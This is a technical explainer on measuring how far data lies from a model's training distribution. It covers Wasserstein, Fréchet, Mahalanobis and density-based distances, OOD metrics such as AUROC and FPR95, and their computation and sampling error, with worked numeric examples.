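# Measuring how far data lies from a model's training distribution: Wasserstein distance, Mahalanobis distance and embedding trajectories

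## What is out-of-distribution data, and what can be measured about it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a distribution that differs from a chosen reference, usually the model's training data. A model that does well on familiar data can do much worse on OOD data, often with no outward sign. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets that test models on OOD data, including tumour slides from a hospital absent from the training data and wildlife photographs from new cameras. On all ten, models trained with standard methods were substantially less accurate out of distribution than in distribution. However, the researchers had chosen the datasets for this drop in accuracy and left out several others in which the data changed but accuracy barely changed.

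Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far new data lies from the reference data. Some of the measures come from statistics and predate neural networks. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the mass of one distribution must move to turn it into another. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a point to the mean of the reference data, with each direction scaled by how much that data varies along it. A newer group of scores measures how a language model's internal representation of an input changes from layer to layer.

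### In-distribution, near and far

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a program to summarise news by fine-tuning PEGASUS, a pretrained text model, on BBC articles paired with short summaries. The data distribution assigns a probability to every article that could turn up, so it reflects the BBC's subjects, usual article length and house style. Nobody can write this distribution down, but developers have a sample from it, called the reference set. New BBC articles from the same source are in-distribution (ID) data.

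Ren and colleagues found that when the program was given CNN articles, it commonly produced "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. The CNN article is near OOD because it closely resembles the reference, while the recipe is far OOD. Both labels depend on the choice of reference. PEGASUS had already been trained on a great deal of other text before it was fine-tuned on BBC articles, and it is harder to say what counts as OOD for a pretrained model.

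Definitions of OOD vary in strictness. Hofmann and colleagues call an input OOD when its probability density under the reference distribution falls below a chosen threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses a much stricter definition that applies to whole distributions. Nearly all of the new distribution must lie where the reference has almost no probability mass, as with photographs of cars compared with a collection of animal photographs. CNN articles would probably fail that test, because CNN and the BBC can both publish nearly the same agency report, but Ren and colleagues still call them OOD. The looser definition, which counts any different distribution as OOD, is better suited to measuring distance because it allows for degrees.

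The distinction between near and far OOD data is also partly a convention. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues divided OOD datasets by content, counting photographs of other objects as near and handwritten digits as far. ImageNet's 1,000 categories left no clear way to do this, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them, which makes near OOD data harder to detect by definition.

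### What can change

Training data usually comes in pairs, an input x and a label y. One can split their joint probability in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in this joint probability and lists the main kinds by the factor that changes. Suppose a second program sorts the BBC's articles by topic.

- In covariate shift the inputs change and the relation p(y | x) stays put. CNN articles arrive, and a story about the budget still belongs under politics.
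- In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x | y) does not. An election triples the number of politics stories, each of which reads as politics stories always have.
- In concept shift the relation between input and label changes. The editors decide that energy prices now belong under politics and no longer under business, so the same article has a new correct answer.

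A distance computed from inputs can detect only a change in p(x). If the editors redraw their categories and the articles stay the same, every such distance is zero while accuracy falls. Label shift is usually detectable, because a larger share of politics stories changes the mixture of inputs, but the size of the distance doesn't reveal the cause. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. The two definitions can also overlap, so *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) counts a change as covariate shift only if p(x | y) changes as well.

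For image benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is one of the known classes, and reserve OOD for new classes. A distance computed on the images may well register the blur, which would lower the distance measure's score on their stricter tests.

### From articles to vectors

Measuring distance requires representing text as numbers, which a language model already does when it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector from the previous layer's vectors, including those of other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called an embedding, or feature vector.

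An article of 500 tokens thus has 500 embeddings at each layer, and an article of 300 tokens has 300. To compare the two, one needs a single vector of fixed length for each. The usual method is mean pooling, which averages over the tokens:

z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

where h₁ to hₙ are the embeddings of the n tokens. Three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4) give z = (2, 2). Ren and colleagues compute one such average from the last layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the article, and another from the last layer of the decoder, the part that writes the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, take the average at every layer instead, which yields a sequence of vectors, the embedding trajectory. Averaging does throw away word-by-word detail, sometimes the very detail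 that set a text apart.

Comparing a model's embeddings, rather than raw pixels or words, is useful because raw data puts similar things far apart. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes a large share of its pixel values, though the picture looks the same. "Prime minister resigns" and "PM quits" mean the same thing but have no words in common. A model trained to do something useful with the data tends to give such pairs similar embeddings.

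Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found some experimental support for this in *Failing Loudly*. They simulated many kinds of shift on two image datasets and used statistical tests to detect it, once on raw pixels and once on the class probabilities from a trained classifier. With 500 test images, and each dimension tested separately, detection accuracy was 0.47 on pixels and 0.65 on the classifier's outputs. With 10,000 images, accuracy was 0.72 and 0.79, so tests on pixels can also detect shift but need more data.

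Probability models of raw pixels can make worse errors. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, discuss Glow, a model that assigns a likelihood to any image. After training on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of objects such as frogs and trucks, Glow assigns a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to its own training images.

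A drawback of using a representation is that many different inputs share the same one. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is trivial to construct a shift that changes the inputs but not their representations. They guess that such shifts are rare when nobody is trying to produce them.

### One input or a whole collection

A dataset distance is one number for the gap between two sets of data, used to judge whether a collection has shifted. An OOD score is used to judge whether a single article is odd. Each input gets its own score, which is meant to be higher the less the input resembles the reference data, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Counting the odd articles in a collection is not enough to tell whether the collection has shifted.

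A collection of articles can shift even when no single article in it is unusual. Suppose that an embedding were a single number, and that BBC articles followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Twenty new articles all lie within 0.5 of the mean. An OOD score that measures distance from the mean gives all twenty low values, and any threshold that flagged one of them would also flag most BBC articles. Yet only about 38% of BBC articles fall within 0.5 of the mean, so the chance that twenty independent ones all do is 0.383²⁰, or about five in a billion. The collection has clearly shifted, perhaps because the new articles are all rewrites of one agency report.

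Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a standard result that if each of d coordinates independently follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, nearly all draws lie at a distance of about √d from the mean. With 1,024 dimensions, that distance is 32. The density is highest at the mean, but almost no draws land near it. A score based on distance from the mean would still rank an input there as the most normal possible. Nalisnick and colleagues propose a test that rejects a batch of inputs when its average log-likelihood is either too high or too low.

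Real collections shift in this way too. In one simulation, Rabanser and colleagues removed images of a single class from the test data, so every remaining image was an unaltered member of the original dataset. Their best method (tests on the classifier's probabilities) had a detection accuracy of 0.07 on this shift with 200 test images and 0.70 with 10,000. They also found an unplanned case in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the official training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set. No single six looks wrong and the difference did not harm the classifier, but a test comparing the two groups gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

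Other shifts of this type are harmful. Koh and colleagues call a shift a subpopulation shift when every group in the test data also occurs in the training data and only the proportions differ. In their illustration, a model that classifies land use from satellite images has an accuracy of 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. If those accuracies hold and the mix of images changes from 80% American and 20% African to the reverse, overall accuracy drops from 50.8% to 37.3%, even though no image comes from a region new to the model.

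Conversely, a few very odd inputs can go undetected in a large ordinary batch. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10% of the test images, detection accuracy with 200 images was 0.28, compared with 0.70 when they altered all of them. They suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. They also state that their framework, which compares whole distributions, cannot determine whether a given sample is in or out of distribution.

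Scores for single inputs can also help detect a change in the population, provided one compares all the scores instead of just counting alarms. In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) score every input in a batch and compare the distribution of those scores with that of a reference batch. Their statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the example of the twenty articles, all of the new scores lie below 0.5 but only 38% of the reference scores do, a gap of 62 percentage points. This approach does not work with every per-input score. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) also compared scores across batches, and they report that single-input methods often miss changes in the population.

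### How to grade an OOD score: AUROC and FPR95

Researchers test an OOD score on inputs they already know to be in-distribution (ID) or OOD. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose three BBC articles have scores 1, 2 and 5, and three recipes have scores 3, 4 and 6. There are nine ways to pair a recipe with an article. The recipes with scores 3 and 4 each score higher than two of the articles, and the recipe with score 6 scores higher than all three. The recipe therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

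AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, and lower is better. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, which can change the result. With only three inputs per class, catching 95% means catching all three. If OOD is positive, the threshold must drop to 3 to catch every recipe, and the system then wrongly flags the BBC article with score 5, giving an FPR95 of 1/3. If ID is positive, the system must accept every score up to 5 to keep all the BBC articles, and it then lets in the recipes with scores 3 and 4, giving an FPR95 of 2/3 from the same scores. Swapping the classes and reversing the direction of the score does not change AUROC.

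Published numbers differ in whether they treat ID or OOD as the positive class. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, treat ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues, in the next version of the same benchmark, treat OOD as positive, as do Ren and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes FPR95 as the share of OOD samples that the detector mistakes for ID. Readers cannot convert FPR95 from one convention to the other without the underlying scores.

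The same detector can also look much better on one metric than on the other. Hofmann and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on a summariser trained on BBC news, with articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as the OOD data. Computed on the input embeddings, it had an AUROC of 0.69, which suggests a mediocre but usable detector. Its FPR95 was 92%, meaning that with the threshold set to accept 95% of BBC articles, it also accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Far OOD data is much easier to detect. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), an image detector with CIFAR-10 as its reference had an FPR95 of 37.26% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with other classes, and 0.00% on handwritten digits.

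Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose one input in a thousand is a recipe, and a detector catches 95% of recipes while flagging 5% of news articles. That FPR95 would be excellent for near-OOD detection, but the detector would still raise about fifty false alarms for every recipe it caught.

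## How does the Wasserstein distance compare two datasets?

To compare two datasets with the Wasserstein distance, we represent each article or image as a point, usually its embedding, and divide a total mass of 1 equally among the points in each dataset. The distance comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving material as efficiently as possible. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives an up-to-date account of its uses in machine learning.

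### Transport plans and ground cost

Suppose the reference set has n points x₁, …, xₙ and the test set has m points y₁, …, yₘ. A transport plan is a table P of non-negative numbers in which Pᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. Each row must add up to 1/n, the mass at each reference point, and each column must add up to 1/m, the mass each test point receives. A plan may split a point's mass, and it must do so when there are two reference points and three test points, because each reference point holds 1/2 and each test point can receive only 1/3.

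The ground cost is the chosen cost of moving one unit of mass from x to y. It is usually a distance d(x, y) raised to some power p of at least 1. The Wasserstein distance of order p comes from the cheapest plan:

Wₚ = ( minimum over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · d(xᵢ, yⱼ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

W₁, also called the earth mover's distance, is the average distance the mass travels. W₂ is the square root of the average squared distance.

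Take reference points 0, 1 and 2 and test points 1, 2 and 6. On a line, matching the points in order always gives a cheapest plan, so 0 goes to 1, 1 goes to 2 and 2 goes to 6:

W₁ = (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2

W₂ = √((1 + 1 + 16) / 3) = √6 ≈ 2.45

Another plan does equally well under W₁. It leaves the points at 1 and 2 in place and moves the point at 0 to 6, so its average distance is also 2. Its root mean square distance is √12, or about 3.46, because squaring gives more weight to one long move than to several short ones of the same total length.

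W₂ is more sensitive to outliers than W₁. Suppose a thousand articles all have the same embedding, and one of them moves 1,000 units away. W₁ between the original and changed datasets is then 1, the same as if all thousand had moved 1 unit. W₂ is about 31.6 when the single article moves and 1 when they all do. Reporting both numbers gives some idea of whether a few inputs account for the distance.

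Two collections of embeddings rarely share a point. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, note that the Wasserstein distance generally stays finite in such cases, unlike some measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Wasserstein distance also increases as the collections move further apart.

### The dual form of W₁

W₁ has an equivalent definition that involves no movement of mass. Take any function f that assigns a number to each point and has a slope of at most 1, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. Average f over each dataset and compare the averages. W₁ is the largest gap that any such function can produce:

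W₁(A, B) = maximum over f of | average of f over A − average of f over B |

In the example, f(x) = x has an average of 1 on the reference points and 3 on the test points, a gap of 2. No 1-Lipschitz function can have a gap larger than W₁, so W₁ is at least 2. The plan in the example moves the points an average distance of 2, and no plan can have an average below W₁, so W₁ is exactly 2.

The datasets can differ even if their means agree. For example, if the reference points are at −1 and 1 and two test points are at 0, both means are 0. But the function f(x) = |x| averages 1 over the reference points and 0 over the test points, and W₁ is 1.

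The dual form of W₁ limits how much a function's average can differ between two datasets. If W₁ between BBC and CNN embeddings is 0.3, the averages of any function with slope at most 1 differ by at most 0.3 between the two sources. If the slope can reach 5, the limit is 1.5. Bounds on a model's average loss under distribution shift use this property. It does not limit how much the function can change for a single article.

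### Gaussians and the Fréchet distance

Finding W₂ normally means searching for the best plan, but there is a formula for two Gaussian distributions, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. A Gaussian has a mean m and a covariance matrix Σ, a table of the variances of its coordinates and the covariances between them. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, give the formula as

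W₂² = ‖m_A − m_B‖² + tr( Σ_A + Σ_B − 2 (Σ_A^½ Σ_B Σ_A^½)^½ )

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root. In one dimension, with standard deviations s_A and s_B, it reduces to

W₂² = (m_A − m_B)² + (s_A − s_B)²

A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is thus √(9 + 16) = 5 away from one with mean 3 and standard deviation 5.

The Fréchet distance applies this formula to the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings, whether or not the embeddings are Gaussian. Its best-known version is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which developers use to judge image generators. They run real and generated images through Inception v3, an image classifier, and compare the embeddings from its final layer. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) describes FID as a W₂ distance, but this is exact only if the embeddings are Gaussian.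 Published FID values are normally the squared distance.

The Fréchet distance depends only on each dataset's mean and covariance. Suppose that half of the reference embeddings lie at −1 and half at 1, perhaps because the articles cover two topics, while the new embeddings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both sets have the same mean and variance, so the Fréchet distance is 0. Moving the negative half of the bell curve to −1 and the positive half to 1 gives the actual W₂, which is about 0.64.

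A 1990 inequality by Gelbrich, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi rely on, implies that the formula never exceeds the true W₂ between two distributions with those means and covariances. A large Fréchet distance therefore implies that W₂ is also large, apart from sampling error, but a small one doesn't show that the distributions are similar.

### Computing the distance

Finding the optimal plan is a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity being minimised and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, here the entries of P. With 10,000 articles in each dataset, P has 100 million entries, and there are 20,000 constraints on its row and column totals. A solver finds the exact distance between the two samples, but its running time grows with the cube of the sample size, so ten times as many articles take about a thousand times as long.

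A faster approach, entropic smoothing, penalizes plans that concentrate each point's mass on a few destinations. The penalty has a weight ε, and the Sinkhorn algorithm finds the best plan as follows.

1. Compute a table K with entries Kᵢⱼ = exp(−cᵢⱼ / ε), where cᵢⱼ is the ground cost. Cheap moves get large entries.
2. Begin with a vector v of ones.
3. Set u = a / (Kv), dividing entry by entry, where a lists the masses of the reference points. This corrects the row totals.
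4. Set v = b / (Kᵀu), where b lists the masses of the test points. This corrects the column totals but may disturb the rows.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until u and v settle. The plan is Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Smoothing introduces an error even when the two datasets are identical. Suppose each has one point at 0 and one at 1, with distance as the ground cost, so that W₁ is 0. With ε = 1, K has ones on the diagonal and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 elsewhere. Both entries of u are 0.5 / 1.368 ≈ 0.366, both entries of v stay at 1, and the algorithm finishes after one round. The plan moves a mass of about 0.134 from 0 to 1 and the same amount back, at a total cost of 0.27. With ε = 0.1, the cost falls to about 0.00005.

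As ε grows, the plan spreads each point's mass more evenly, so the cost in this example approaches 0.5. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the plan approaches an even spread in general. An evenly spread plan contains no information about which points lie near each other. The Sinkhorn divergence partly corrects for this by subtracting half of each dataset's smoothed cost to itself, penalty included, so that identical datasets have a divergence of exactly 0.

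Feng and colleagues report that the Sinkhorn algorithm's running time is quadratic in the sample size, compared with cubic for the exact problem. In the bound that Alvarez-Melis and Fusi give for an approximate solver, halving the permitted error multiplies the running time by eight. The Sinkhorn algorithm is still routinely used. Vandergrift, White and colleagues (2026), in *Measure-to-measure Regression with Transformers*, use it to approximate both W₁ and W₂ when they train models to predict how populations of cells respond to treatment. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, cover the algorithms at length.

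Slicing avoids the large table because transport on a line only requires sorting. One draws a random direction, projects every embedding onto it, sorts the two sets of projected values and matches them in order. The sliced distance averages the resulting one-dimensional distances over many directions (for W₂, it averages their squares and takes the square root). Sorting n values takes time proportional to n log n, so ten times as many articles take only slightly more than ten times as long.

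Choosing the directions at random causes an error that varies inversely with the square root of the number of directions. A sliced distance is also a different quantity from the full distance, and usually much smaller. If every article's embedding moves by 32 units in the same direction, W₂ is 32. In 1,024 dimensions, the root mean square movement along a random direction is only 32 / √1,024 = 1, so the sliced W₂ is 1. Sliced distances are comparable with each other, but not with full Wasserstein distances.

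### Why two samples of the same data look far apart

Even an exact calculation can give a very poor estimate of the distance between two distributions, because it measures the distance between samples drawn from them. Suppose again that embeddings have 1,024 independent bell-curve coordinates with standard deviation 1. Two random embeddings are then typically √(2 × 1,024) ≈ 45 units apart. If we draw two samples of 1,000 articles each from this same distribution, even the closest of the million pairs between them is about 40 units apart. Every plan has to move all of its mass at least that far, so W₁ between the samples is at least about 40, although the true distance is 0.

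An error this large can make a real shift hard to see. If every article in the second sample moves 10 units in one direction, the true distance between the distributions becomes 10, but the typical distance between a pair of articles rises only from 45.3 to 46.3.

In high dimensions, collecting more data reduces the sampling error in W₁ only slowly. Weed and Bach cite a 1968 result by Richard Dudley on this error, measured as the expected W₁ between a distribution and a sample of n points from it. If the distribution has a density in d dimensions, the error cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/d). For bounded data in more than two dimensions, it does shrink at that rate. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, show that it also shrinks at least this fast for unbounded data whose tails are not too heavy. In one dimension, they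 obtain a much faster rate of n^(−1/2).

Fournier and Guillin also sketch why the slow rate is unavoidable. If you divide a cube into n equal cells and scatter n points in it at random, each cell has about a 37% chance of being empty. The distribution still has mass in the empty cells, and a fixed share of that mass must travel a distance comparable to the width of a cell to reach a sample point. If the cube has d dimensions and sides of length 1, each cell is n^(−1/d) wide. With a million cells in 100 dimensions, that width is 0.87, almost as wide as the whole cube.

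If the error follows this rate exactly, the dimension has the following effect.

| Dimension | Error with 1,000,000 samples, relative to 1,000 samples | Increase in samples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 8 times |
| 10 | 50% | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 93% | about 10³⁰ times |
| 1,024 | 99.3% | about 10³⁰⁸ times |

Choosing the points more carefully doesn't avoid the limit, because Weed and Bach's lower bound holds for any set of n points, not only random ones. They also prove that the distance between a sample and its distribution varies little from one sample to the next. The error is therefore mostly a consistent overestimate, so averaging over repeated samples of the same size will not remove it.

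Real embeddings should behave better than this, because their coordinates are not independent. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be far lower than the number of coordinates. For clustered data, their bound on the W₁ error can shrink faster still, up to a certain sample size. If all the data lies in ten clusters of radius 0.01, in a space whose greatest distance is 1, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) up to 25,000 samples, regardless of the number of coordinates. Beyond that, the spread within each cluster begins to matter and the slower rate can take over. The embeddings of a classifier with ten well-separated classes might look somewhat like this, but that would need to be checked.

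### Reducing and measuring the error

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before computing the distance. Ji and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data varies most. They keep enough directions to account for 95% of the variance, but no more than 100. The distance will not reflect a shift along a discarded direction.

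Slicing also helps because each projection is one-dimensional, so the error in its W₁ shrinks as n^(−1/2). In the example with 1,024 dimensions, the 10-unit shift becomes a typical shift of 0.31 along a random direction. The average of 1,000 projected values has a standard error of 0.03, so the shift is easy to detect.

Comparing only the means would also work in this example. With 1,000 articles in each sample, sampling error alone would put the two means about 1.4 units apart, well below the shift of 10. The full Fréchet distance is less reliable here because it also uses the covariance matrices. In 1,024 dimensions, each matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only 1,000 articles.

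Ji and colleagues also measure the error that remains. Their benchmark, Seq-to-Final, contains sequences of image datasets that change over time, and the aim is to train a model for the last period. They compare each earlier period with the last one and divide by an ID-to-ID baseline, the distance between two samples from the last period:

ratio = W₂(training images from period t, test images from the last period) / W₂(training images from the last period, test images from the last period)

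A ratio of 1 means the earlier images are no further from the test images than the last period's own training images are. In one sequence, where every step made the images redder, the ratio was 1.54 for images three steps before the end, 1.28 for two steps and 1.08 for one. For a collection of yearbook portraits, with the years 2000 to 2013 as the last period, the ratio was 1.13 for the 1990s and rose to 1.77 for the 1950s. It then fell to 1.40 for the 1930s, so older photographs were not always further away.

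The baseline is fair only if both distances use samples of the same size, because smaller samples give larger distances. Ji and colleagues trained on 80% of the portraits from each earlier decade but only 40% from the last period, or about 4,200 images for the 1990s and 2,200 for the last period. This probably makes the baseline somewhat too large and the ratio for the 1990s somewhat too small.

The ratio can also be close to 1 when the shift is substantial. In the 1,024-dimension example, the 10-unit shift would give a ratio of roughly 46.3 / 45.3, or 1.02. To judge whether 1.02 is more than chance, one can randomly split the ID data many times and see how much the ID-to-ID distance varies.

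### How the embedding and ground cost decide the answer

A Wasserstein distance can only reflect differences that the embedding captures. Another sequence in Seq-to-Final keeps the broad image classes but replaces the types of object within them. For example, a class of flowers might begin with orchids and poppies and end with roses, sunflowers and tulips. This change barely affected the distance, with ratios of 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00. Ji and colleagues computed the distance from pixels, after PCA, to avoid depending on any particular model. They suggest that the old and new types have similar colours or backgrounds. An embedding from a model that can tell roses from orchids might have given very different ratios.

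The distance can also respond to something irrelevant. Ji and colleagues rotated images by 30 degrees at each of three steps, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the class. The unrotated images had a ratio of 1.12 to the final ones, rotated by 90 degrees, while the images from the two intermediate steps had ratios of 1.55 and 1.53. Rotating a square image by 30 or 60 degrees leaves black corners that a 90-degree rotation doesn't, and these corners affected the pixel distance more than the angle did.

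The choice of ground cost can reverse a comparison even when the embedding stays the same. Take a reference embedding (1, 0) and two new embeddings, (10, 0) and (0, 1). By Euclidean distance, (10, 0) is much further from the reference, at 9 units compared with 1.41. Cosine distance depends only on direction, so (10, 0) is at distance 0 and (0, 1) is at distance 1. Feng and colleagues use cosine distance because they first scale all embeddings to the same length. The right choice depends on whether the length of an embedding means anything in the model being used.

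Euclidean distances also depend on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every embedding by ten makes the Wasserstein distance ten times larger without changing the data. If the distance between one pair of datasets is 5 using one model's embeddings, and the distance between another pair is 8 using a different model's, the second pair isn't necessarily further apart.

One can also make outliers count for less by using unbalanced transport, in which a plan may delete mass in one place and create it in another at a fixed cost. Peyré describes a version in which deleting a unit of mass and creating it elsewhere costs 2, so no move needs to cost more than that. For the reference points 0, 1 and 2 and the test points 1, 2 and 6, the best plan now leaves 1 and 2 in place, deletes the mass at 0 and creates it at 6. The average cost is 2/3, and would be the same if the test point at 6 moved to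 600.

### Adding labels to the ground cost

All of these distances compare inputs alone, so they cannot detect concept shift. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi include labels by changing the ground cost. Their optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) represents each label by the distribution of the inputs that carry it. The cost of moving an input x with label y to an input x′ with label y′ is

( d(x, x′)ᵖ + Wₚ(inputs labelled y, inputs labelled y′)ᵖ )^(1/p)

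OTDD is then the minimum transport cost under this ground cost. It contains one transport problem inside another, because comparing two labels requires a Wasserstein distance.

Suppose that politics articles have the embedding 0, articles on energy prices 5 and other business articles 10, with equal numbers of each. The editors then move energy prices from business to politics. The distance on inputs alone is 0 because the embeddings stay the same. With p = 1, the old and new politics categories are 2.5 apart, because half of the new category lies at 5, and the old and new business categories are also 2.5 apart. The old business category, at 5 and 10, is 5 away from the new politics category, at 0 and 5. The transport plan with the smallest total distance leaves every article in place, so the distance between the labelled datasets is the average distance between each article's old and new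 categories, (2.5 + 5 + 2.5) / 3 ≈ 3.3.

OTDD does not use label names, so it can compare datasets that have no labels in common. Swapping two names also does not affect the distance. If the editors called all politics articles "business" and all business articles "politics", OTDD would still be 0, although a classifier trained on the old names would now be wrong about all of those articles.

If the class names matter, one can compare the two datasets' inputs one class at a time and average the results, as Ji and colleagues also do. The last step in one of their sequences reverses the numbering of the ten classes. Just before that step, the ratio was 1.00 on inputs alone and 1.12 class by class.

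Computing OTDD exactly is slow. For datasets of n examples with large classes, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi give a worst-case running time proportional to n⁵ log n for the distances between labels. They therefore treat each class as a Gaussian and use the closed formula, which reduces this part to about n²d + d³ for embeddings of dimension d. By Gelbrich's inequality, the result never exceeds the full OTDD. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) uses slicing to further reduce the computation needed to compare datasets.

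Alvarez-Melis and Fusi designed OTDD to help choose which dataset to pretrain a model on. They tested it on five collections of small images, pretraining a small network on one collection and fine-tuning it on another. The distance correlated strongly with how much pretraining reduced the error. The closest pair was the MNIST digits and the handwritten letters from EMNIST, while USPS, another collection of digits, was further from MNIST. EMNIST was also the best collection to pretrain on for MNIST, so the distance predicted the benefit of pretraining better than subject matter did here.

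They found a similar correlation for seven text classification datasets, using embeddings from BERT, a pretrained language model. When the target dataset had only 100 examples per class, fine-tuning BERT on another dataset first often gave much worse results than using BERT directly. In all of these experiments the model was trained further on the new data, so they do not show how an unchanged model's accuracy varies with distance.

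## How do other dataset distances differ from the Wasserstein distance?

The dual form of W₁ uses functions with a slope of at most 1. A different set of functions gives a different distance, and distances of this type are called integral probability metrics. The f-divergences instead compare the two probability densities point by point. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) cites a proof that total variation is the only distance in both families.

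Two normal distributions illustrate most of the differences. Let P = N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q = N(δ,1) be the same curve shifted right by δ. The optimal transport plan moves every point by δ, so W₁ and W₂ both equal δ.

### Distances based on densities

Write p and q for the densities of P and Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over data from P, of the logarithm of their ratio:

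KL(P‖Q) = ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

For the bell curves this equals δ²/2, which is 0.5, 2 and 50 for shifts of 1, 2 and 10.

The KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. Suppose 99% of a new collection follows the BBC distribution and 1% consists of recipes, which have probability zero under the BBC distribution. The KL divergence from the new collection to the BBC is infinite, because the density ratio is infinite for a recipe. In the other direction it is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

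The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with M, an equal mixture of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. In the recipe example it is about 0.003.

Total variation (TV) is half the area between the two densities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

TV also equals the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. In the recipe example, that event is "the text is a recipe", and TV is 0.01. TV is the Wasserstein distance when the ground cost is 1 for every move, however short, so it depends only on how much mass has to move, not on how far.

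The Hellinger distance uses square roots of the densities:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

With this formula, the Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 1. Some texts, such as *Deficit Estimates for the Logarithmic Sobolev Inequality* (2018), leave out the ½, which raises the maximum to √2. One advantage is that, when the coordinates are independent, 1 − H² for the whole distribution is the product of the 1 − H² values for the separate coordinates.

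Because of this product, small differences accumulate in high dimensions. Suppose each of 1,024 independent coordinates shifts by only 0.1 standard deviations. For a single coordinate, 1 − H² is 0.99875 and TV is 0.04, so the two distributions are nearly identical. For all 1,024 together, 1 − H² is 0.28 and TV is 0.89.

*The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013) notes that KL also limits the size of the other distances, although it isn't a metric. For example, TV is never more than √(KL/2), which is 0.5 when δ = 1, where the actual TV is 0.38. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collects inequalities of this kind for ten distances.

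### Why KL needs densities

A dataset is a finite set of points and has no density. Two samples of embeddings usually have no points in common, even if they come from the same source, so comparing them point by point gives a total variation distance of 1 and an infinite KL divergence. Both measures, as well as the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances, therefore require estimating the densities first.

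A histogram estimates a distribution by counting the points in each cell of a grid. With ten bins per coordinate, two coordinates need 100 cells and 1,024 coordinates need 10¹⁰²⁴, nearly all of which are empty. *Wireless Dataset Similarity* (Morais, Alikhani and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for radio data, where flattening a 32 × 32 channel matrix also gives 1,024 numbers. It recommends projecting the data into fewer dimensions before computing a distance.

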